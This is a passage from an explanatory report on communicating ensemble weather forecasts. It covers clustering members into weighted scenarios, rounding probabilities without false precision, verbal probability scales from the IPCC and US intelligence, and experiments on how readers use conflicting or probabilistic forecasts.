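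The 57% is also only about one standard error above an even chance, since the standard error is about 7 percentage points if the 51 members are independent. The software assigns a pattern only to the central member of each cluster, so other members may not share it. If four of the 29 members in clusters 2 and 3 kept the positive NAO, the count would fall to 25 out of 51, just under half. "More likely than not" is about as strong as the wording should be. A forecaster with access to all the members could match each one to a pattern and count them directly.

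### What a written discussion contains

US forecasters explain their reasoning in a forecast discussion. The Weather Prediction Center's *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2026) of 19 March shows the usual layout. It opens with a headline about an early heat wave, gives an overview of the weather pattern, and then assesses the models and how predictable the weather is. The assessment can be brief when the weather is easy to forecast. In the center's *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2025) of 1 June, the forecaster used a "consensus approach" and reported that the latest model runs mostly agreed.

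The Climate Prediction Center, the part of the National Weather Service that issues outlooks for the second week, publishes the weights in its blend. Its *Prognostic Discussion for 6 to 10 and 8 to 14 day outlooks* (2026) of 4 June gives 33% to the American ensemble mean, 34% to the European and 33% to the Canadian. Weighting by the number of members each centre contributes to WPC's hundred would have given 30%, 50% and 20%, so readers can tell that this forecaster treated the centres equally. The discussion also rates confidence at 4 out of 5. Readers need both the weights and the confidence rating, because a forecaster might choose equal weights when the models agree or when there is no good reason to prefer one of them.

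The Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for 6 to 10 and 8 to 14 day outlooks* (2025) of 31 December reports that a nearly equal blend gave below-normal pressure heights over most of mainland Alaska, while the American ensemble mean had above-normal heights over the whole state. This tells readers where the blend is least secure, but a comparison of three means doesn't show how many members had above-normal or below-normal heights.

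The best examples of discussions that name clusters come from WPC's 2026 test. Participants had 40 to 60 minutes to study old forecasts of a past storm and write a short discussion as if the storm had not yet happened. Coleman reprints four of these discussions. The fullest covers the January 2026 winter storm around Shreveport, Louisiana, at a lead time of three days. The outcome depended on how quickly a low near Baja California would merge with a trough crossing the Rocky Mountains. An early merger would bring more freezing rain, while a late one would let Arctic air move farther south and bring more snow.

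| Sentence | Content, in plainer words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arctic high pressure moves south as the low rejoins the main flow on Friday and Saturday | What the forecasts agree on |
| 2 | Rain, ice and snow spread quickly along a stalled front on Saturday and Saturday night | Timing |
| 3 | The area gets mixed precipitation, with most confidence in crippling freezing rain near the Louisiana–Arkansas border | Main forecast and impact |
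| 4 | How quickly the low merges is still uncertain | Cause of the disagreement |
| 5 | About half the members, in clusters 2 and 3, have more ice | First scenario and its share |
| 6 | The other half, in clusters 1 and 4, have more snow and less ice | Second scenario and its share |
| 7 | Shreveport has a 50% chance of nearly half an inch of ice, "with the half of the members with a faster phasing" | Chance of a damaging amount |
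| 8 | About 20% of members bring heavy precipitation to the whole area, and the other 75% keep it mostly in the north | A separate disagreement about amounts |

The forecaster first states what the members agree on and explains why they disagree on the rest. In sentences 5 and 6, the forecaster also combines four clusters into two scenarios that matter to residents, ice and snow. Two clusters can differ in the upper atmosphere and still have the same effect on the roads. The forecaster can add their shares because no member belongs to two clusters.

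Sentence 7 is ambiguous. It could mean that all the early-merger members produce that much ice, which makes the overall chance 50%, or that only half of them do, which makes it 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The percentages in sentence 8 add up to 95%, and the forecaster doesn't explain the other 5%. The forecaster also doesn't mention a blend or when the question should settle.

A forecast discussion written six days before the February 2026 snowstorm gives no cluster numbers or shares, but it explains that the ensemble mean hid a group of members with a much stronger storm. The kind of storm that developed would depend on a low approaching the Pacific Northwest. The forecaster promised more detail by 20 February.

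Forecasters would have only partly kept that promise. By three days before the storm, they were confident that a major storm would form off the coast, but they still didn't know how much snow would fall in New York. The discussion would have been more accurate if they had promised an answer about the storm's strength and track and warned that snowfall amounts might take longer.

The three-day discussion of the same storm mistakenly describes both pairs of clusters, 1 and 4 and then 2 and 3, as "further west". The forecaster presumably meant "east" for clusters 2 and 3, because the next sentence contrasts a western track that brings heavy snow to the whole area with an eastern track that keeps the heaviest snow at the coast. Readers can recover the meaning only because the forecaster also described the impacts.

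### "Which cluster is right?"

The question forecasters asked Lamberson and colleagues most often in WPC's early sessions was how to tell which cluster would be the most accurate. The team answered that this was "beside the point", because the tool is meant to show the range of outcomes.

The 2026 participants failed to identify the best cluster beforehand, and sometimes there may be no single best cluster. In the Shreveport discussion, clusters 1 and 3 were on opposite sides of the split between snow and ice, yet each turned out best on a different measure. It is understandable that people look for the best cluster in advance, because US forecasters still have to produce a single value for each place several days ahead, and Lamberson and colleagues judge their tool by its best cluster after each event.

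Picking one cluster also gives all the others a weight of zero. Coleman allows that this may be worthwhile close to the event, when less uncertainty remains.

Ensemble sensitivity analysis helps identify what will decide between the clusters by searching the members for earlier weather features that vary with the outcome. For the February storm, it identified a trough south of Alaska. Forecasters could expect clearer guidance once this trough reached the West Coast, where there are many more measurements. However, the technique assumes a roughly linear relationship between these features and the outcome, and some test participants noted that coastal storms don't always develop that way.

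One participant compared the forecaster's job to describing a railyard, because several days ahead it is more useful to show where the tracks divide than to guess which one the train will take. Before the test, most participants tended to report one scenario, or a most likely one with an alternative. Afterwards they favoured reporting several. The week of training changed forecasters' opinions, but the test did not measure whether the new messages led to better decisions.

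### When the forecast changes from run to run

Besides the ensembles, forecasters and the public follow single high-resolution runs from each centre, which can jump from one scenario to another between updates. Rutz and colleagues point out that any single ensemble member would also do this.

Suppose 60% of members have an early front and 40% have a stalled one. If each new run were an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance that two successive runs would disagree is

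2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

A forecaster who followed the latest run would change the forecast at almost half of updates, even though the probabilities had not changed. Real runs share much of their information, so they should switch scenarios less often. With clusters, a forecaster can see that the new run has moved to an existing scenario and can leave the weights unchanged.

A shift in the whole ensemble from one run to another is a reason to change the forecast. On 20 February 2026, the 75th percentile of New York snowfall for one day of a storm (the amount that a quarter of the members exceeded) rose from 2 inches in one run to 8 inches in a run started 12 hours later. The clusters had also shifted over the previous days. Six days ahead, a small group of members had an unusually deep, slow trough, and by three days ahead that scenario was close to the overall mean.

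Forecasters can't follow changes between updates by cluster number, because today's cluster 1 may be yesterday's cluster 2 with a few more members. A name such as "the stronger storm" still makes sense after the next update.

An outlying run may still be worth mentioning. Six days before the February storm, the main American run was far from the American ensemble's members and showed a severe storm. Participants expected people to see this run online, so they wanted to acknowledge it early and explain that it was only one of many possibilities.

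### Low-end and high-end cases

Emergency managers need to know how bad things could get as well as what is most likely. Forecasters prepare much of this advice with the DESI (Dynamic Ensemble-based Scenarios for Impact-Based Decision Support Services) viewer. It shows the temperature and precipitation in each scenario, the variation within a cluster, and the layers of warm and cold air above a particular place.

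Every group in the January exercise used DESI for its five-day messages. Half showed scenarios and half showed the chance of exceeding a given amount. The groups that avoided scenarios said there were too many possible outcomes or that the mix of snow and ice was too complicated for the public. Three days ahead, only two of the six groups showed clusters.

Forecasters can report both the overall probability and the clusters. *Operational and prototype ensemble clustering post-processing approaches at the Met Office* lists the chance of crossing a threshold within each cluster as one way to present the results. For the cold front, the overall chance of a maximum below 4°C was 59%, but it was about 98% if the front arrived early and practically zero if it stalled. A road manager who receives all three numbers can update the plan as soon as the front's timing becomes clear.

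For a single place, forecasters often use the 10th and 90th percentiles as the low-end and high-end amounts. Even when the forecast is reliable, one outcome in five falls outside this range. An hour before the February snow period began, the National Blend of Models' range for New York was 4 to 29 inches, and LaGuardia airport's total of 22.5 inches fell within it. The range is very wide, but a city that had planned only for the middle would have had too few ploughs in the high-end case.

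Percentiles can mislead when forecasters map them over a whole region. Suppose a band of snow drops 12 inches on a northern town and none on a southern one in half the members, and the reverse in the other half. The 90th percentile is 12 inches in both towns, so a map of "worst cases" shows 24 inches in total, although every member has only 12. Participants saw the same problem in the January storm. Heavy snow farther south would have meant less farther north, so a map of 90th percentiles would have shown a false alarm or the wrong type of precipitation over a large area.

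A state official who has to divide ploughs between the towns therefore needs the two scenarios. But a cluster's average understates the worst case for either town, because averaging smooths out the largest amounts. Local percentiles are more useful for a city manager, and a few complete scenarios, with the high-end amount within each, are more useful for a regional planner.

### A form for reporting a clustered forecast

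Seven items would have prevented most of the problems in these examples.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact quantity, place and period | The American and Canadian ensembles count sleet as snow and the European one doesn't, so forecasters comparing January's "snow" totals were comparing different things |
| What the scenarios agree on | Readers may take doubt about one detail for doubt about everything. In February, forecasters were confident of heavy snow on the coast and unsure only about places inland |
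| The main forecast and the blend behind it | Readers can't tell when a forecaster has left something out. One group working on Boston dropped the European members from its message three days before the storm |
| The alternatives, named by their weather and impacts | Cluster numbers change between runs, and a slip such as "west" for "east" can reverse the meaning |
| The weight of each scenario and where it comes from | Readers can't tell a count of members from a judgement, or an overall chance from a chance within one scenario, as in the Shreveport discussion |
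| Low-end and high-end amounts | Cluster averages hide the extremes, and planners may prepare for too little |
| What will settle the question, and when | People can't judge whether to act now or wait, and a forecaster who only calls the situation uncertain may seem evasive |

Coleman recommends two or three scenarios when none is clearly the most likely, and warns against very specific percentages from an uncalibrated ensemble. He also advises plain words, such as "storm" instead of "system", and simple graphics about impacts. For the cold front, a forecaster could fill in the form like this:

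> Tomorrow's maximum temperature in the town depends on a cold front that every ensemble member brings close to the town. The front will probably arrive early (60%) and keep the maximum near 2°C, and wet roads may freeze after dark. If it stalls to the west (40%), the maximum will be near 17°C. A maximum near 8°C, the weighted average of the two scenarios, is very unlikely. There is a one-in-ten chance of a maximum below 1°C and the same chance of one above 19°C. These probabilities come from counting the ensemble members, each weighted equally. This evening's run should show whether the front is slowing down.

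## How to state probabilities without false precision

Suppose a cold front arrives early in 77 of 100 ensemble members, with a maximum temperature near 2°C, and stalls in the other 23, with a maximum near 17°C. A forecaster who announces a 23% chance of a stalled front has counted the members correctly, but the figure may be falsely precise, meaning that it is more exact than the evidence supports.

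| Form | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many digits | "The front has a 23% chance of stalling" | Round to "about 20%" |
| Too narrow a range | "The chance is between 19 and 27%" | Widen the range to allow for errors that the members share |
| One number for separate outcomes | "The maximum will be 5.5°C" | Give both temperatures and the chance of each |

### How far to round

The standard error of a 23% share is 4 percentage points if the hundred members are independent, and 14 points if the correlation between them is 0.1. Another hundred members run the same way could easily have given 19% or 27%, so the last digit means little.

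Rounding adds an error of its own. If a forecaster rounds to steps of h points, the rounding error is about equally likely to lie anywhere between −h/2 and h/2, which gives it a standard deviation of h/√12. The total error is then

√(SE² + h²/12)

where SE is the standard error of the share.

| Rounded to the nearest | Total error, independent members | Total error, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
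| 1 point | 4.2 points | 13.9 points |
| 5 points | 4.4 points | 14.0 points |
| 10 points | 5.1 points | 14.2 points |
| 20 points | 7.1 points | 15.0 points |

Rounding a probability to steps no larger than its standard error raises the total error by at most 4%. If the ensemble members are independent, this allows steps of about 5 points, so "23%" becomes "25%". If they are correlated, steps of 10 points add almost no error, so "23%" becomes "20%".

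Probabilities close to 0 or 100% need finer rounding steps. Rounding a 2% chance to the nearest 5 points turns it into zero, and someone planning for a flood would ignore it. Forecasters should also finish their calculations before rounding. In a 100-member ensemble, two clusters with 23 and 12 members have a combined share of 35%, but rounding each share to the nearest 10 points first gives 30%.

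### A range for the probability

A forecaster can also publish a range. The usual rule of two standard errors either side gives 15 to 31% for independent members, but for correlated ones it gives −5 to 51%, which is impossible. A better method is to keep every probability p that could plausibly have produced the observed share s:

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

This 95% range runs from 16 to 32% with a hundred independent members. If the members have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as nine independent members, and the range widens to 7 to 55%.

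Even the wider range accounts only for sampling error among the members. Only a record of past forecasts can correct for an underdispersed ensemble or a model that stalls too few fronts. If clusters with 20 to 25% of the members came closest to the observed weather in 36 of 120 independent past cases, the forecaster should publish 30%, with a standard error of about 4 points.

Giving a probability as a range often makes no difference to an immediate decision. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. A road manager should therefore treat "16 to 30%" like "23%". The range is useful when the manager can wait or has other evidence, because a wide range means new information could change the figure a lot.

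### When one number is not enough

As in the earlier example of a front, the weighted average of the two scenarios, here 5.5°C, is a temperature that almost never occurs. Rounding it to 5°C doesn't help. If each cluster also has the same spread as in that example, one standard deviation either side of the average gives a range of −1 to 12°C, which leaves out nearly all the warm outcomes, so the forecaster has to give both temperatures.

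Forecasters should not publish only the average of the scenarios when the outcome is unlikely to be near that average, or when users would act differently in each scenario. The average is enough for users who add up many cases, such as an energy company estimating heating demand over a whole winter.

### Likelihood and confidence

Two forecasters can both say 23% even if one has evidence from years of similar cases and the other has only a single ensemble. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, most people would say a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and they would be highly confident in that figure.

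The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales, likelihood and confidence. Its current rules come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence is a judgement about the finding itself, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, according to SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*.

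US intelligence agencies make a similar distinction. *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty and forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Earlier estimates, including the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, had used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by ordering regular reviews of how analysts express uncertainty.

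For the stalled front, a forecaster could write:

> The front has about a 20% chance of stalling. Confidence in this figure is low because most of the members in which it stalls come from one centre.

The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales are easy to confuse. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between them remained unclear. Helgeson and co-workers proposed a mathematical model relating the two, but *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't apply the model coherently and might mislead readers by trying.

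The IPCC does not appear to have replaced the 2010 guidance in 2025 or 2026. The IPCC says member governments agreed in February 2025 on the outlines of the Seventh Assessment's three main reports. Background material from the IPCC (2026) describes a workshop on assessment methods whose aims include advice on systematic reviews of research.

### Fixed probability words

Vague words can cause serious misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

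Both the IPCC and the US agencies try to prevent this by giving each word a numerical band. The IPCC bands below are for the 2007 report, as listed by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
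| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A 23% chance is "unlikely" on both the IPCC and American scales, but a 40% chance is "unlikely" only on the American one. The IPCC bands also overlap, so "unlikely" can correctly describe a 30% chance or a 3% chance. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that organisations' scales vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few.

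### How readers interpret the words

Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, aged 18 to 71, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought possible.

The volunteers were in four groups. A control group of 65 saw only the words. A second group of 67 could open the IPCC's table of bands at any time. The remaining 91 saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. One group of them saw the full IPCC band, and the other saw a narrower range inside it.

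| Term | IPCC band | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended, and the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. The separate table helped only slightly. With it, 14% of readers' ranges fell fully within the IPCC's bands, compared with 6% without it. These figures exclude "more likely than not", which was not on the official scale. Wintle, Fraser and Wills note in *Verbal Probabilities* that readers often ignore such guidelines.

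Printing numbers beside the words reduced the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the correct band from 53% to 41%. Printing narrower ranges made readers' own ranges narrower but did not significantly improve their best estimates.

Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the sentences to balance the number of terms, and three of these had a double negative, such as "unlikely" that cyclones "will not" become more intense. The double negatives may have confused some readers, but they probably don't explain the main result, because two of the three "very unlikely" sentences were unaltered, and readers' estimates didn't differ systematically between sentences with the same term.

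Later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one campus. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) describes similar findings from a nationally representative American sample in 2012 and from citizens of 25 countries in 2014. In a summary for the IPCC (2016), Budescu reports that readers in every sample of the international study took the statements as closer to 50% than intended, and that including numbers again helped considerably.

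Another drawback of "unlikely" is that, in eight experiments with 4,150 participants, people saw less scientific agreement behind it than behind positive phrases such as "a small probability" (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). For the stalled front, "a small chance (about 20%)" is therefore better than "unlikely".

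### The case for precise numbers

Many analysts believe that exact probabilities imply more rigour than judgement can provide. Friedman and colleagues quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except stronger conviction. They tested this view on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world politics sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

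They divided the probability scale into bands, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. If precise numbers were mostly noise, this rounding should not have made the scores worse. The table gives the average rise in Brier score (higher is worse), with the median in brackets. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Bands | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
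|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two, like "we judge" or its opposite | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Sorting probabilities into coarse categories made every group of forecasters less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The result held for different subjects, time horizons and scoring rules. Coarse categories therefore discard real information, and the loss is large when there are only two or three categories.

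The very large percentages for superforecasters are partly due to how low their scores were to begin with. If someone gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Moving the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the score to 0.005, which is still very good but about fifty times as high. Seven equal bands raised the score by 16% on average for superforecasters' predictions between 15 and 28%, the range that includes the stalled front, compared with 86% for predictions of 14% or less. Friedman similarly told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

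These results don't show that forecasters need single percentage points. About three-quarters of the forecasts were already multiples of 5%. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bands each person could use with no statistically detectable loss. The average for superforecasters was 11.3 bands, each about 9 percentage points wide. The study's regression suggests three to four bands for a typical participant outside that group. But smaller losses are detectable in people who made more forecasts, so a low number of bands may reflect a short record as well as less skill.

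The comparison probably understates the harm of using words, because it assumes that readers take each band's midpoint, which Budescu's volunteers didn't do. If the true chance of a stalled front is 23%, a reader who interprets "unlikely" as 33% has an expected Brier score of 0.187 instead of 0.177, an increase of about 6%. Rounding 23% to 20% raises the expected score by only 0.5%.

The tournament's evidence has some limits. The participants were volunteers, and they made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not apply to forecasts many years ahead. They all gave numbers, so Friedman and colleagues could only simulate what would have happened if some had used words.

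### Forecasters with and without a record

A forecaster with a long record can repeat this test on old forecasts and publish probabilities in the largest steps that don't worsen the score. The length of the record also limits how small a difference in probability anyone can check. A forecaster needs about 280 independent cases to tell a 23% chance from a 28% one at two standard errors, and about 7,100, or more than 19 years of daily forecasts, to tell 23% from 24%. Weather on neighbouring days is related, so the real requirement is higher.

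A forecaster without a track record should still give a number, since even untrained people in the tournament lost accuracy when Friedman and colleagues reduced their forecasts to three bands. Steps of 10 percentage points are a reasonable start, with a note on where the number comes from. Untested forecasters should be careful with extreme probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues moved predictions in the lowest and highest of seven equal bands to the midpoints, the median score across all forecasters improved by 0.5%, which suggests some of those predictions were too confident.

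Practice and training can help. Participants with an hour of probability training could support about 0.7 more bands than others with similar records, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

### When to give no weights

A forecaster may have scenarios but no good basis for weighting them. If the forecaster leaves out the weights, a reader who sees two scenarios may reasonably treat them as equally likely. If one scenario has a 23% share of the ensemble members, 23% is closer to the true chance than 50% is whenever the true chance is below 36.5%, the midpoint. Unless the forecaster has reason to think the chance is higher than that, a rough 20% is more accurate than leaving readers to assume 50%. ODNI likewise tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

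Publishing a weight can be less accurate than giving none when the weight depends mostly on an arbitrary choice. In the earlier example of a mostly European cluster, three ways of weighting the centres gave 63, 51 and 26%. If there are only two scenarios, giving no weight amounts to an even split, which is closer to the truth than 63% whenever the true chance is below 56.5%, as it would be under two of those three choices. The forecaster can still explain that the answer ranges from 26 to 63% depending on which centres one trusts.

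Weights that add up to 100% also imply that one of the listed scenarios must happen. If the weather fell outside every cluster in a tenth of similar past cases, the forecaster should reserve 10% for "something else" and reduce the other weights in proportion. The stalled front's 23% then becomes 21%, which still rounds to 20%.

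## What readers do with forecasts that disagree

A forecast with several weighted scenarios helps only if readers make better decisions with it and still trust the forecaster afterwards. Psychologists have studied both decisions and trust, but mostly with simpler material, such as a temperature with a probability, a range of values, or two experts who disagree. Applying their results to clusters therefore requires inference. Nearly all the decisions were simulated, though some researchers paid participants small sums for doing well.

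### Salting a road

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc of the University of Washington tested whether people decide better when a forecast includes a probability, in research they began publishing in 2012. They asked 304 psychology students to play the manager of a road company for 120 winter days. Each day the students saw a forecast of the overnight low. They then either paid $1,000 in play money for salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. If p is the chance of freezing, leaving the road unsalted costs $6,000 × p on average, so salting pays when

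p > 1,000 / 6,000 = 17%

A student who decided well could earn about $5 to $10 in real money.

One group saw only the forecast temperature. The other groups also saw either the percentage chance of freezing, that chance expressed as a number of days out of 100, or advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule. Joslyn and LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck didn't affect the scores. The table shows how much more each group spent per day than a perfect player.

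| Forecast | Extra cost, average error 3.3°F | Extra cost, average error 6.5°F | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Averaged over both sets of forecasts, showing the percentage saved $108 a day compared with showing the temperature alone, a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. But the table covers only the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the less accurate ones first, the format made no significant difference, and trust stayed low even after the forecasts improved. Adding probabilities may not help a forecaster whose recent record is poor.

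Joslyn and LeClerc compared decisions across two sets of forecasts with the same temperatures. The forecast errors were twice as large in one set, which raised the chance of freezing. On 22 days when salting was the right choice in either set, students without probabilities salted less often when the errors were larger (58% of the time instead of 63%), while students with probabilities salted more often (72% instead of 64%). A reader who sees only an ensemble mean likewise cannot tell that the spread has increased if the mean stays the same.

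Probabilities worked less well for small risks. When the chance of freezing was 17 to 23%, students who saw the percentage left the road unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Few students described a clear decision rule, but those in the percentage group who described one gave an average threshold of 31%, nearly twice the best value. If an icy scenario has a weight of 20%, the expected cost of not salting is $1,200. This is more than the cost of salting, so the manager should salt, but many readers would probably leave the road unsalted. A small cluster can therefore get too little attention even if its weight is correct and the reader understands it.

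Advice alone didn't solve this, because students followed it for only about three days. In a further experiment with 170 students, Joslyn and LeClerc combined the advice with the percentage. The average daily cost was $1,034, compared with $1,121 for the temperature alone, and total errors fell from 41% to 34%. Even so, students given both still chose not to salt in 60% of the cases where the risk was small but high enough to justify salting.

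### False alarms

People might ignore such advice because mild nights often follow it. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with a similar game, using 388 students and a penalty of $5,000, which made 20% the best threshold for salting. The computer recommended salt at a 10, 20, 30 or 40% chance of freezing, and half of the students who received advice also saw the percentage.

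Raising the threshold from 20 to 30% lowered the share of false alarms from 64 to 60%, but the computer missed six of the 18 freezing nights instead of two. The average daily cost fell only from $1,050 to $1,033, which was not statistically significant. Keeping the 20% threshold and showing the percentage lowered the cost to $991 and made students follow the advice more often. The drop in false alarms was small, so this is a weak test of whether reducing them helps. The results still suggest that a forecaster worried about losing trust through false alarms should publish a severe but unlikely scenario with its probability rather than wait until it becomes more likely.

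Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. About 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed home during Hurricane Ike in 2008, but field data on earlier hurricanes suggest that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. Neither finding shows whether a different forecast would have changed people's decisions.

### Vague agreement and precise conflict

A cluster display gives readers several answers instead of one vague one. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, compared people's reactions to equally believable sources that either agreed on something vague or contradicted each other, with equivalent information in both cases. In three studies, people generally preferred vague agreement and found the conflicting sources less credible.

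The preference was strong for good outcomes, but people were almost evenly split when the outcome was bad, and they preferred conflict when a bad outcome was very likely, possibly because conflict leaves room for the more hopeful source to be right. The loss of credibility did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. People reading about a dangerous storm may therefore not mind seeing conflicting scenarios but still think less of the forecaster.

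Professionals react less consistently. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 US insurance professionals to set hypothetical prices for insuring homes against $100,000 of damage from a flood, a hurricane or a fire. Each received estimates of the yearly risk from two modelling firms. Either both firms estimated 1%, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2%, or one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

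| Hazard | One-year price under conflict, compared with the shared range |
|---|---|
| Flood | 8.5% higher, not significant |
| Hurricane | 13.9% higher, not significant |
| Fire | 8.3% lower, significant |
| All three | 4.5% higher, not significant |

When the estimates for fires conflicted, 44% of the insurers agreed that at least one firm had done its work badly, compared with 15% when both firms estimated 1%. The insurers didn't show a general dislike of conflicting estimates, but they have plenty of data on house fires, so they probably expected competent firms to agree. Disagreement may damage a forecaster's credibility most when readers think the question is easy.

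Prices were also about 25% higher for the shared range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher for conflicting estimates, than for the agreed 1%. Cabantous and colleagues interpret this as a dislike of uncertain probabilities, but averaging could explain most of it. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which raises the expected loss by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. They tried to allow for averaging, but they give the expected loss as $1,125, which is too low. Averaging doesn't affect the comparison between conflicting estimates and the shared range, because both use the same two numbers.

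### Two experts on sea level

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, used material closer to a cluster display. They showed 130 students in New York two experts' forecasts of sea-level rise over 50 years at ports in southern California. The students gave a best guess, a range of likely values and a confidence rating. They could win money if their best guess was close to a value the researchers simulated from the forecasts.

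| The two experts' forecasts | Average best guess | Average width of students' range | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 to 40 inches | 25.9 inches | 23.3 inches | 4.3 |
| 10 inches and 40 inches | 25.1 inches | 21.7 inches | 3.8 |
| 10 to 25 inches and 25 to 40 inches | 25.2 inches | 20.1 inches | 4.0 |

All three pairs cover 30 inches, but the students' ranges were narrower in every case, and narrowest when the experts gave adjoining ranges. Conflict lowered confidence by about a third of a standard deviation. Students also rated the conflicting forecasts as less credible, less complete and less likely to be accurate.

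When one expert forecast 10 inches and another forecast 40, students guessed about 25, which neither expert had predicted. Readers shown weather scenarios from two clusters may also guess a value in between, even if the forecaster never publishes an average. Forecasters should therefore say outright when such values are unlikely.

A second study, with 937 online participants, varied whether and how two ranges overlapped. Participants rated pairs that partly overlapped, or had one range inside the other, much like agreement on a single vague range, and rated pairs that only touched or had a gap between them like conflict. The effect on confidence was about a tenth of a standard deviation, much smaller than in the first study, and participants' choices of insurance for their bets did not differ significantly.

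### How clusters turn vagueness into conflict

These ratings suggest that the way a forecaster divides an ensemble can change how readers see it. Suppose the members' temperatures follow a single bell curve with a mean of 8°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. A forecaster could report a range of 5 to 11°C, one standard deviation either side of the mean. K-means with two clusters would instead divide the curve at 8°C:

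| Cluster | Mean | Standard deviation | Range reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder | 5.6°C | 1.8°C | 3.8 to 7.4°C |
| Warmer | 10.4°C | 1.8°C | 8.6 to 12.2°C |

The ranges have a gap between them, so Benjamin and Budescu's participants would probably have seen a conflict. Yet the most likely temperature, 8°C, is in the gap. The clustering made ordinary imprecision look like a choice between two forecasts. When an ensemble has a single peak, one range represents it more accurately and is probably easier to trust.

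When the ensemble really has two peaks, the forecaster can still present the scenarios as parts of one forecast instead of as rival predictions. Smithson suggests that people dislike conflict partly because they have to disagree with at least one source. Readers can accept a statement such as "the front will probably arrive early, but it may stall" without choosing a side, which they can't do with "the European model says rain and the American model says sun."

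That advice is plausible but untested. In Benjamin and Budescu's first study, it made no significant difference whether the two experts used the same model or different ones. But readers always saw two experts, so the study didn't test how they would react to one forecaster with two scenarios.

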